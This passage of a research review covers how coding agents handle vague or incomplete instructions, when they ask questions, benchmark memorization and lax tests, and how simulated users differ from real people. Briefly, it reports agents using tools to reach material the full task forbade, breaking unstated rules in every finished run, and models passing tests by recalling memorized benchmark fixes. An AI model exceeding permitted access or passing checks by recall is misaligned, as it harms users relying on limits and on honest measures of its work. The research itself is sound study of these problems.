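| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Huang and colleagues did not simulate a user, so an agent that asked a question got no reply. Some runs therefore count as unfinished because the agent sensibly stopped to wait. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same model and harness's average result on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the user supplies every missing detail, even if the agent asked about only some of them, so the estimate is generous.

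In the bottom row, where the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a rule. In one scheduling task, the complete request forbids access to certain material. The altered request doesn't mention it, but the tools for reaching it are still available. An agent has no cue that a rule exists and little reason to ask, so the zero reflects the missing rules more than the agents' skill. Agents may also break unstated rules less often outside the test, because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that violate them.

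Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied how agents act on unclear instructions for running and maintaining computer systems. They kept the correct action fixed and varied how clearly the instruction stated the purpose, the target and how much of the system an action could affect. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Cues about how far the damage could spread did little to make them more careful.

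In AM-Bench, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, which seems to contradict LHAW's result for blurring. The two studies probably involve different kinds of vagueness. An ambiguous goal in AM-Bench has several possible readings, one of which is right, so the agent can succeed by guessing. With LHAW's "a specific shade of blue", the agent can tell that there is one right answer but has little chance of guessing it.

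Vague instructions also changed which models did best. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna led with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth of five on average across the vague versions. The order was the same in the estimates that assume questions were answered, so unanswered questions don't explain the change. Models asked questions in 27% of vague runs with the NullClaw harness, against 9% to 11% with the other three, so a low rate of asking can come from the harness as well as the model. NullClaw trailed Codex, OpenAI's harness, by 2.3 percentage points in the observed results but led it by 6.4 in the estimates.

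### Details the agent already knows

A deleted detail is hidden only if the agent can't get it elsewhere. On a software task, an agent may reconstruct it by running the program and reading the surrounding code. Doing so is legitimate, and most users would be glad not to be asked. In the hidden condition of Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 explored so widely and tried so many solutions that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems to save money.

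The code seems to be an important source of missing details. *ClarEval* (2026) uses short, self-contained programming problems, such as one in which a list must be "organized" but the instructions omit that this means sorting it in ascending order. According to the same article for programmers, baseline success was 89% with clarified instructions and 9% with ambiguous ones. Edwards and Schuster's silent agent, which had a whole code base to read, dropped only from 70% to 55%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and removed different details.

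An agent can also solve a task by remembering the published fix, which wouldn't help it with a private project or a new fault. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspected that Qwen 3 Coder did this. In one task about how to read two-digit years in dates, the agent was given no details, but it cited internet standards from memory, decided that the program's fixed cutoff of 70 was wrong, and wrote a correct fix. It may have used general knowledge or remembered the fix itself.

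OpenAI found clearer evidence of memorization in its 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall the benchmark's problems. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the report for some problems. Given only part of one sentence from a Django report, GPT-5.2 named the right class, method and new condition. Ambig-SWE's summaries, which keep some of the original technical terms, might prompt recall in the same way. GPT-5 knew the answers and had up to 15 turns for each problem, so the results show what the models had memorized rather than what they use in ordinary work. But in one normal attempt, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the report didn't mention, along with the Django version that introduced it.

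Both reconstruction and recall raise scores in the hidden condition and so shrink the measured benefit of asking. Success rates alone can't show whether an agent got the missing details by asking, inferring or remembering. Detection results are also harder to interpret, because an agent that recognises a problem and already knows the fix has no need to ask, but is scored as having failed to notice the gap.

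OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. On February 23, 2026, the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes the benchmark as retired and argues that every leaderboard should publish checks for leaked answers and a list of the hidden requirements its tests assume. The benchmark's decline affects Ambig-SWE less than an ordinary leaderboard, because Ambig-SWE compares the same model on the same problems under different conditions. This cancels out some of the effect of memorized answers, but not all of it, since they help an agent less when it has the full report.

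### Requirements that no user stated

Unit tests can also require behavior that even the original report omits, so no question to the user could reveal it. One SymPy report describes a root-finding function that misses the root zero. The developer who fixed it repaired two other reported faults at the same time, and the tests check all three.

Agents usually fail a problem like this under all three conditions, which lowers the full-information rate and hides some of the benefit of asking. An agent that remembers the fix can still pass, and OpenAI found signs that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass for this reason. Such an agent appears to be good at filling gaps, although the report didn't contain the information needed to fill this one.

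Tests can also be too lax. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the source of LHAW's software tasks, found tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's automated review did so in 4.1%. If the tests don't cover a deleted detail, an agent can ignore it and still pass. This may be how agents completed some LHAW tasks without asking questions.

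Writing new tasks keeps models from recalling known solutions but doesn't prevent unstated requirements. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, whose creators wrote and reviewed the instructions instead of taking them from public reports. *TestJack* counts a requirement as ambiguous if the instructions don't state it and most of the models that pass the task's tests ignore it. By that standard, 29 of the 113 tasks were underspecified.

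Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) changes the tests instead. Its instructions read like ordinary messages between colleagues. An AI agent follows experts' recipes to write tests that fit each submitted solution, so a fix shouldn't fail just because it uses a different function name. However, the test-writing agent has to decide which differences matter to the user, and it too has to guess when the instructions leave this out.

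## Whole coding sessions with a simulated developer, 2026

In Ambig-SWE and LHAW, the simulated user answers questions but never looks at the agent's code. People who use coding agents usually look at the code, and often realise what they want only when they see a first version. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers sent an agent an average of 8.2 prompts per problem, and 52% of their requests for code changes refined something the agent had already changed. Even an agent that fills every gap in the opening request may have to revise its work several times without breaking the parts that were right.

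In 2026, several groups built benchmarks around whole coding sessions. Some of their simulated developers inspect the code and ask for revisions, and some stand in for real people whose sessions were recorded.

### What happens in real sessions

Much of the evidence about real sessions comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of sessions from developers who chose to log their work in public code repositories. King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, cite the first release of *SWE-chat*, from April, in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time and agents asked for clarification 1–2% of the time. The September release has almost 18,000 sessions, more than three times as many. In that release, users pushed back about 46% of the time, or 50% with interruptions included, and agents asked for clarification about 3% of the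 time.

The 46% is the share of user prompts that were labelled as pushback in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A small language model labelled each prompt as a correction, a rejection, a report that something didn't work, or none of these, and the first three count as pushback. A change of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", counts as a correction, so not all of the 46% reflects mistakes by the agent. The model's label matched people's judgment of whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

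The 3% is a share of all Claude Code's turns, including those in which it only had to explain code or save a change and had nothing to clarify. Agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns that involved writing code, compared with 2.7% of turns that involved explaining or testing it. The paper's examples of these stops use the agent's built-in question tool, so the count may leave out questions typed in an ordinary message.

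The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how many corrections the agent would have prevented by asking a question. If a user reports that a supposedly finished feature still crashes, the agent probably understood the request but wrote faulty code. The sample is also unusual because about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, and sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely are missing.

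### A developer who reviews the code

Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal but corrects how the agent carries it out. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) models its simulated developer on this type. It takes 25 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE Atlas, which includes tasks on reorganising existing code. It uses the complete task description as the hidden intent and still scores the final code with the original tests and written criteria.

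The simulated developer can search and read the agent's files but can't run or edit them, and it doesn't know the tests. Its instructions are to open with a short, vague request and approve any reasonable plan. Once there is code to review, it raises one problem at a time, with exact details, until the work matches the description.

In VagueBench, an agent uncovers a hidden detail by asking a precise question. Here, if the agent asks precise questions before writing any code, the simulated developer may answer "your call, check the repo" and still insist on a particular answer later. This benchmark is therefore a better test of handling corrections than of asking good questions at the start.

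| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved with simulated developer | Increase in cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.5 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 2.9 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 2.1 times |

The middle columns are based on one and two runs of the 75 tasks, respectively. The fall of over 20 percentage points for the two best models is too large to attribute to chance, but Sonnet 4.6's fall is about two tasks and could be chance.

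Most of the drop in the solve rate doesn't depend on the nitpicking. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral simulated user, whose generic prompt told it to supply the requirements when asked. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user and 22.7% with the nitpicker played by the same model. In one session, the neutral user gave a long specification in its first message and approved the first version of the code. Some of the drop may therefore come from details that a simulated user leaves out when it restates the task in its own words.

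A model's review of 287 failed runs suggests other causes as well. Bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels it assigned, and misunderstandings about 14%. Another 12% were for cases where the simulated developer had never mentioned something the tests required, which Raghavendra and colleagues accept are probably faults in the benchmark. A run could have several labels, so these percentages aren't shares of the failed runs. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the simulated developer had given the rest.

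### From the opening request to the tests

One task concerns kcp-go, a networking library. The simulated developer wants one connection to carry several separate streams of data, and its private description specifies the names of functions, settings and counters. The table shows a session published with the benchmark, then the approval and testing that end a normal run.

| Stage | What the simulated developer does | What can go wrong |
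|---|---|---|
| Opening | Describes the feature, leaves the internal design to the agent and asks for a quick plan | It reveals too much. This opening already included a long specification. |
| Plan | Calls the plan "generally fine" but specifies what one function should return | It approves a poor plan, and the agent builds on it. |
| First version | Says the settings are wrong and lists the ones it wants | It gives the list incompletely or inaccurately. |
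| Second version | Asks for exactly six traffic counters | It sees the counters in the code but can't run them to check that they count. |
| Third version | Rejects a pair of functions for opening a stream and asks for a single one | It insists on a difference that a real developer might not mind. |
| Fourth version | Notices that a function for identifying streams is missing | It stops at this gap and overlooks another. |
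| Approval | Accepts the work when it finds nothing else to correct | It approves code that doesn't work. |
| Tests | Plays no further part | The tests require something it never mentioned. |

In a failed run of this task, the counter for bytes sent stayed at zero, and streams vanished while they still held unread data. Running the code would expose such bugs much more reliably than reading it, though a careful reader might spot them.

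The last fault in the table occurred in a task for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The simulated developer asked for a function that checks a web address against a list of permitted sites. The tests also called the function without a list and expected it to use a built-in one. No message mentioned this, so the agent's function failed.

How thoroughly the simulated developer inspects the code depends on the model that plays it. When Opus 4.8 was the agent, GPT-5.5 as the developer ran an average of 90 commands to inspect the work, and Opus 4.7 ran 19. The agent solved 30.7% of the tasks with GPT-5.5 as the developer and 22.7% with Opus 4.7. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that closer review gives the agent a more complete set of requirements. But GPT-5.5 as the agent did no better with closer review, so the effect isn't consistent.

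### Users who can't see the code

King and Flanigan give the simulated user no access to the code. They turned the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified into conversations that open with a paraphrase of the bug report's title, without the details needed for a fix. The simulated user knows the full report but not the solution, the tests or the developers' discussion, which Ambig-SWE's simulated user could read.

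A language model simulating a user without access to the code may still claim to have run it. The simulated user therefore checks each reply for invented facts and impossible actions before sending it. Human reviewers found no fault in 97.5% of conversations with this check and in 82.5% of those without it. This is good evidence that the simulated user keeps to its role, but it doesn't show that real users would write similar replies.

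The best of three agent designs fills in a form as it talks to the user. For a bug, the form might have entries for the expected behaviour and the steps that reproduce the fault. The agent marks each entry as unknown until it has an answer. Averaged over four models, this design solved 46.9% of the problems, compared with 44.1% for an agent designed to ask about ambiguities and 32.9% for a standard coding agent.

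With the form, GPT-5-mini solved 58.8% of the problems and the larger GPT-5 solved 58.0%. In one conversation, GPT-5 sent a long list of questions and the simulated user answered only two. GPT-5 didn't repeat its question about invalid inputs and handled them wrongly. GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions about the same problem. On a sample of 50 problems, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 68% to 40% when the user stopped replying after the opening message, so the user's later replies supplied information the agent needed.

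*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to write a whole program instead of repairing one. Its 480 tasks, 40 in each of 12 programming languages, are derived from existing open-source projects, and the researchers wrote a complete specification for each task. At exposure level L1, the agent gets a short request that hides many details. L2 restores some of them, and L3 leaves out only a few. The tests stay the same at every level, so differences in score should reflect how much the agent knew at the start.

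The agent may ask up to 16 questions. The simulated user can reply only with prewritten answers, up to three at a time, so it cannot invent requirements. At L1, Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of the test cases and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%, although GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements (74% versus 70%). No model produced more than 13 programs that passed every test.

Peng and colleagues compared the exposure levels on 50 of the smaller projects. They also tried adding all the prepared answers to the L1 request, so that the agent didn't have to ask. Four of the six models still did worse with this request than with the complete specification, which presents the same requirements in an organised form. Scores didn't rise steadily from L1 to L3, so more information at the start didn't always help.

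Examples that the agent could run helped much more. One model, GLM-5.1, passed 37.4% of the tests when it had to ask for sample inputs and outputs, and 61.8% when it was given the same samples as ready-made test files, even though it found slightly fewer of the hidden requirements in the second case. A low score on ICAE-Bench can therefore come from trouble using answers as well as from poor questions.

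### Rebuilding a user from a recording

In all these benchmarks, the experimenters have a full description of the task before the session begins. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use the messages a real person sent to a coding agent to infer what that person wanted. They started with 11,260 recorded sessions, just over half of them from SWE-chat, and kept the 109 in which they could restore the original code, identify a clear goal and check the result.

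A recorded message may make no sense when sent to a new agent. For example, the original user might have written "don't commit that yet" because the agent had saved a change too early, but the new agent may not have saved anything. For each recorded follow-up, the researchers' software therefore infers an intent and the condition that prompted the user to speak. After each of the new agent's turns, a language model reads a summary of the agent's work and decides whether one of the conditions applies. If none does, the model sends no message and the agent continues.

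As a result, the benchmark contains requests that arose in real work, some of which an experimenter might never think to include. It also has evidence of what made a person step in and in what order. However, the selection makes the benchmark less realistic, because Wu and colleagues kept only about 1% of the sessions and favoured clear goals over open-ended work.

The experimenters also no longer have a complete copy of the intent *g*, only evidence of it from the recording. If the original user never commented on a function's name, they may have liked it, not cared or not noticed. Their messages were reactions to one agent's work, so the recording can't show what they would have said about a different design.

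A model judge checks each result against a fixed list of goals derived from the recording. Of the 93 original solutions that the researchers could extract, only 73 passed. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned how the agent worked, such as whether it found the cause of a fault before editing, which can't be judged from the finished code. Some extracted solutions were incomplete, and others were faulty, including one that left the main bug in place. Wu and colleagues treat that one as an imperfect solution, but the recording may not show whether the user overlooked the bug or had decided to leave it for later.

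Among the seven agents tested, success ranged from 40% for MiniMax-2.7 to 63% for Opus 4.8. The weaker agents also needed more corrections, as one would expect if the simulated user responds to the quality of the work. However, Wu and colleagues' own measures may not reveal a poor simulator.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with several simulated users, all run on the same model. They adapted SWE-Interact's simulated developer by giving it requirements inferred from the recordings. Their own simulated user records what would satisfy each of the user's intents and what would lead the user to raise or drop it. They then used a language model to look for errors in the replays.

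| Simulated user | Let the agent continue where the real user stepped in | Asked for work the real user never requested | Raised something too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together | 96% | 45% | 13% |
| SWE-Interact, adapted | 3% | 70% | 53% |
| SWE-WhatIf | 6% | 52% | 33% |

Each figure is the share of replays with at least one such error. SWE-Together's simulated user often had no suitable recorded message when the new agent took a different path, so it accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. The adapted SWE-Interact user often erred the other way, by asking for extra checks.

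*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) addresses the same balance by giving its simulated user target rates based on real sessions. The user should accept about 55% of results without objection, correct about 30% and report a failure in about 7%. The rates discourage needless criticism, but a user that followed them strictly would object to a good agent as often as to a bad one.

Kim and colleagues tested whether simulated users can distinguish an agent told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to from an agent told to avoid them. The score combined success with the number of messages the user had to send. The agent told to avoid those actions won 66% of comparisons with SWE-WhatIf's simulated user, 56% with SWE-Together's and 51% with the adapted SWE-Interact user, where 50% means no difference.

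The amount of detail in the user's opening request also affected which agent did best. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models and Claude Opus 5.5 third on 26 tasks with detailed openings, and they swapped places on 32 tasks with brief ones. Each model attempted each task only once, so the exact order is uncertain.

SWE-WhatIf still treats silence as acceptance, and its simulated user can't make a request that the recording doesn't support. Kim and colleagues partly checked the result by asking 16 people to review replays of their own sessions. Thirteen agreed that their simulated selves made requests and reacted as they would. They marked 49% of the individual replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Three said the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go.

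## Simulated users compared with real people, 2025–2026

SWE-WhatIf asked 16 people whether a program had imitated them well. Larger studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the results when people and simulated users work with the same AI systems. A simulated user that matches people in how it writes, how often the agent succeeds with it, or which agents it rates highest may not match them in the others.

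### Ratings of tutors and writing assistants

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine language models. In about half of them, the model tutored the worker through a maths problem, and in the rest it helped the worker write an email, a blog post or a piece of fiction. The workers chose their own problem or topic and rated the model from 1 to 10 afterwards. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each worker in a conversation with the same model, and used GPT-4o again to rate that model.

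They sorted the conversations into 27 groups per task (nine assistants, each at three levels of difficulty or with three types of document). They then measured the rank agreement between human and simulated ratings with Spearman's ρ. When no two groups tie,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of groups and *d* is the difference between a group's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If two rankings of four assistants differ only in that the top two swap places, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

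A simulated user that knew only its task and reasoned before each message reached 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the worker raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The profiles covered habits such as message length and feedback style, and for writing they also covered the worker's preferences about the document. In tutoring, the profile cut the average message from 90 words to 24, much closer to the workers' average of 16. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, compared with over 5 dollars for a human one.

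The gain from profiles is hard to interpret because GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation it then imitated. A worker with a poor tutor may have pushed back more and asked for more repetition. The profile gives those habits to a simulated student who meets the same tutor, so it may reflect the tutor as well as the worker. Profiles taken from a worker's other conversations would avoid this problem.

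It is also unclear how well the method separates good assistants. The workers gave similar ratings to all the writing assistants except the two small Phi-3 models. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulated user to rate 18 writing assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality and Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57. People don't agree closely on such ratings. Among pairs of workers who used the same assistant on the same writing topic, 42% gave ratings more than a point apart.

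### Models trained to be the user

Language models that play users have usually been trained extensively as assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM to play the user instead, using 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to predict the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to end the conversation where the user had.

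The researchers compared it with ordinary assistants that they prompted to act as users.

| Measure (%) | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | UserLM (8 billion parameters) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 66 | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| Words copied from the summary (lower is better) | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy in ending conversations (F1 score) | 15 | 1 | 64 | – |
| Human-written, according to an AI detector | 0 | 3 | 80 | 90 |
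| Stayed in the user's role | 80 | 39 | 94 | – |
| Stuck to its goal | 89 | 71 | 95 | – |

In the test of roles, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 60% of the time. Some people would also guess, but the table has no human figure for comparison.

According to the paper's summary, better assistants make worse simulated users. Its results support a weaker claim, since GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini on three of the six measures and lost on the other three. Zhou and colleagues provide broader evidence from a study in which 451 people played τ-bench customers. On their 100-point index of similarity to people, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 59.2. The GPT models' scores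 rose instead, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. A more capable model may therefore be a better or worse simulated user, so experimenters have to check.

As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on 65 maths and programming tasks when another GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks. UserLM often added demands of its own, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands, which GPT-4o almost never did as the user. It also conveyed somewhat less of the original task. The score doesn't distinguish failures caused by realistic vagueness from failures caused by the user misstating the problem.

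### Eighteen shopping tasks in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had real people attempt some of τ-bench's retail tasks. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

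The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the tasks with US participants. The matching figure for the simulated customer is 50%, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level. To compare the two level by level, they adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|.

Here *s*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with the simulated customer at difficulty level *i*, *h*ᵢ is its success rate with people on the same tasks, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. An error of zero means the rates match at every level. For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. This is much larger than the 4.8-point difference between the averages because gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

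The gaps were largest on the hardest tasks and on tasks the agent had solved 60% of the time with the simulated customer. With people, the agent solved 30.8% of the hardest tasks, which it had never solved with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the tasks at the 60% level. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderate ones.

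### Five failures in a row

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably regression to the mean. A task is at the 0% level if the agent failed it five times in a row, which takes some bad luck unless the task is impossible for the agent. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, the chance of five straight failures is 0.8⁵, or 33%. New runs of such tasks would give a higher success rate even if the customer hadn't changed.

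The size of the effect depends on the distribution of true rates, which nobody knows. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, a task with *k* successes in five runs has an expected true rate of (*k* + 1) / 7. Tasks at the 0% level would then average 14% on new runs, tasks at the 60% level 57%, and tasks at the 100% level 86%. Luck could explain nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks, but only 3 of the 21 points at the 60% level. The gap at the 60% level is therefore better evidence of a real difference, though it is based on three tasks.

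On the same assumption, the calibration error would be about 9 points even if people behaved exactly like the simulated customer. Regression to the mean would also account for part of the agent's lower success with participants outside the US on tasks at the 80% and 100% levels.

The researchers also reran the tasks with a less polite simulated customer. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But chance alone would move about 11 tasks if all true rates were equally likely, so the result is not evidence of an effect. Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and comparing people against a second set of runs would have avoided the problem.

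Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by average success rate across all 31 of their simulated users, so bad luck with any one of them had little effect. Over 165 tasks, GPT-4o's calibration error was 9.6 points, and separate groups of people differed by 8.1 points. The study used a stronger agent and included airline tasks, so its results can't be used to correct the earlier figure of 15.1 points. They do suggest that a good part of that figure came from the small number of tasks and the way those tasks were sorted.

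### Dialect, age and blame

Regression to the mean can't explain differences in success between groups of people, who all drew from the same 18 tasks.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
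| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Speakers of Standard American English had about 1.8 times the odds of success of African American Vernacular English speakers, after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap widened from 8 points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest, but the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 people, compared with about 40 in the others. The analysis included only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so it can't separate dialect from other differences between these groups. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

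Conversations with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. In the simulated conversations, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures and the customer alone for 40%. In those with people, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who reads only simulated failures would therefore see more of the agent's mistakes and fewer of the misunderstandings that arise when a person follows a request only partly.

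### A customer who types three words

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know how customers behave as well as whether the agent succeeds. Their index averages six scores out of 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcome + ratings) / 6.

The first four scores compare messages on how customers write, how much they reveal and when, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react when things go wrong. The outcome score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The last score measures how closely the simulated customer's survey answers about the agent match real people's.

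Each comparison of messages uses the Dice coefficient. If a behaviour has rate *m* in the simulation and *h* among people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(*m*, *h*) / (*m* + *h*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

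Three separate groups of participants worked through all 165 tasks, and people scored 92.7 on the index, based on the agreement between the groups. The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The index is an average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 because its messages were so different from people's. But its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, so it might be a better choice than its ranking suggests for an experimenter who only needs success rates.

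In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote full sentences, added that it had unfortunately forgotten the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help. GPT-4o took three turns and the participant took eight. In an airline task where the agent looked up the wrong booking, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do in the meantime.

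The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The typical gap is smaller, because 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, but the agent still did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues describe such simulated customers as an "easy mode" for agents.

The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate people, including UserLM, than with the participants. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated goal card rather than to realism. UserLM, whose index was 62.0, sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A model can apparently learn to write like a user in open-ended chat and still be unable to play a customer with several fallback wishes. This is a further reason to doubt that UserLM's lower scores on the maths and programming tasks come mainly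 from realism.

The measure of reactions is the weakest part of the index. It counts frustrated or accusing words and changes of plan across all of a customer's messages, including those that don't follow a mistake by the agent. *ConvApparel*, a collection of shopping conversations between people and AI systems, includes a more direct test that varies the quality of the service. A simulated shopper trained only on good service changed its behaviour when the service was poor, much as real shoppers did.

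### A prompt that asks for more human behaviour

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5 mini's behavior as a simulated user by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. They tested the prompt on 50 tasks.

| Measure | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
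| Messages that express doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages that show emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change the plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and pacing improved, but the model's messages now contained too much doubt and less emotion, despite the instruction to show frustration. The score for reactions fell from 73.6 to 50.1, which explains much of the drop in the index. Small changes can move that score a lot because the behaviours it counts are rare. When emotional messages fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, the Dice coefficient for emotion fell from 100 to 70. The larger calibration error is more worrying, although 50 tasks is a small sample for that too. The researchers say the experiment doesn't rule out a better prompt.

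A prompt that suits one model may not suit another. GPT-5 mini changed its plan less often than people did on these tasks, whereas in the main study GPT-4o changed its plan more than twice as often as people did. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical name and a home city from one of the countries, the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya. They sorted the tasks again each time, so part of both changes may be due to chance.

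### Why models slip back into the assistant's role

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a cause inside the model. They gave Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, 720 recorded conversations and asked it to reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Each time, they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it began to answer. The average difference is the role vector:

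*v* = average of (*a*(user) − *a*(assistant)).

Both reflections are about the same conversation, so the topic should largely cancel out and leave a direction associated with the role. Directions for traits such as "cooperative" and "accommodating" mostly pointed the opposite way, though the relationship was modest.

Steering means adding *v* to the activations while the model writes. When the researchers asked the model for a request for help with flat-pack furniture, it wrote one long sentence about reviewing the manual and organising the parts without steering, and two short, plain sentences with it. This change in behaviour is better evidence than a correlation would be that the direction has something to do with the role.

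In 100 longer conversations, activation along this direction fell as turns accumulated. This fits a simple account of drift, in which the instruction to play a user moves the model only partway from its trained role and the effect then fades. In related work on training, Naous and colleagues got better user models when they started from a base model, which hasn't yet been trained as an assistant, than when they started from a finished assistant.

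This account is incomplete, however. In the tutoring task from *SimulatorArena*, higher activation correlated only moderately with more realistic messages (0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length). Profiles with detailed instructions on writing style lowered activation in the longer conversations, but in the tutoring task, profiles improved realism far more than steering did. On a scale of 1 to 5, steering raised similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73, while a prompt with a profile, a length limit and a reasoning step raised it to 3.50.

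Strong steering also exaggerates students' doubt and mistakes. The simulated students expressed doubt in 57% of messages, compared with 34% for real students, and made mistakes in 25%, compared with 10%. When Jeong and colleagues combined strong steering with a profile of the student's writing style, similarity fell from 3.49 to 3.20. The vector seems to represent users in general, so too much of it makes the simulation less like the individual student.

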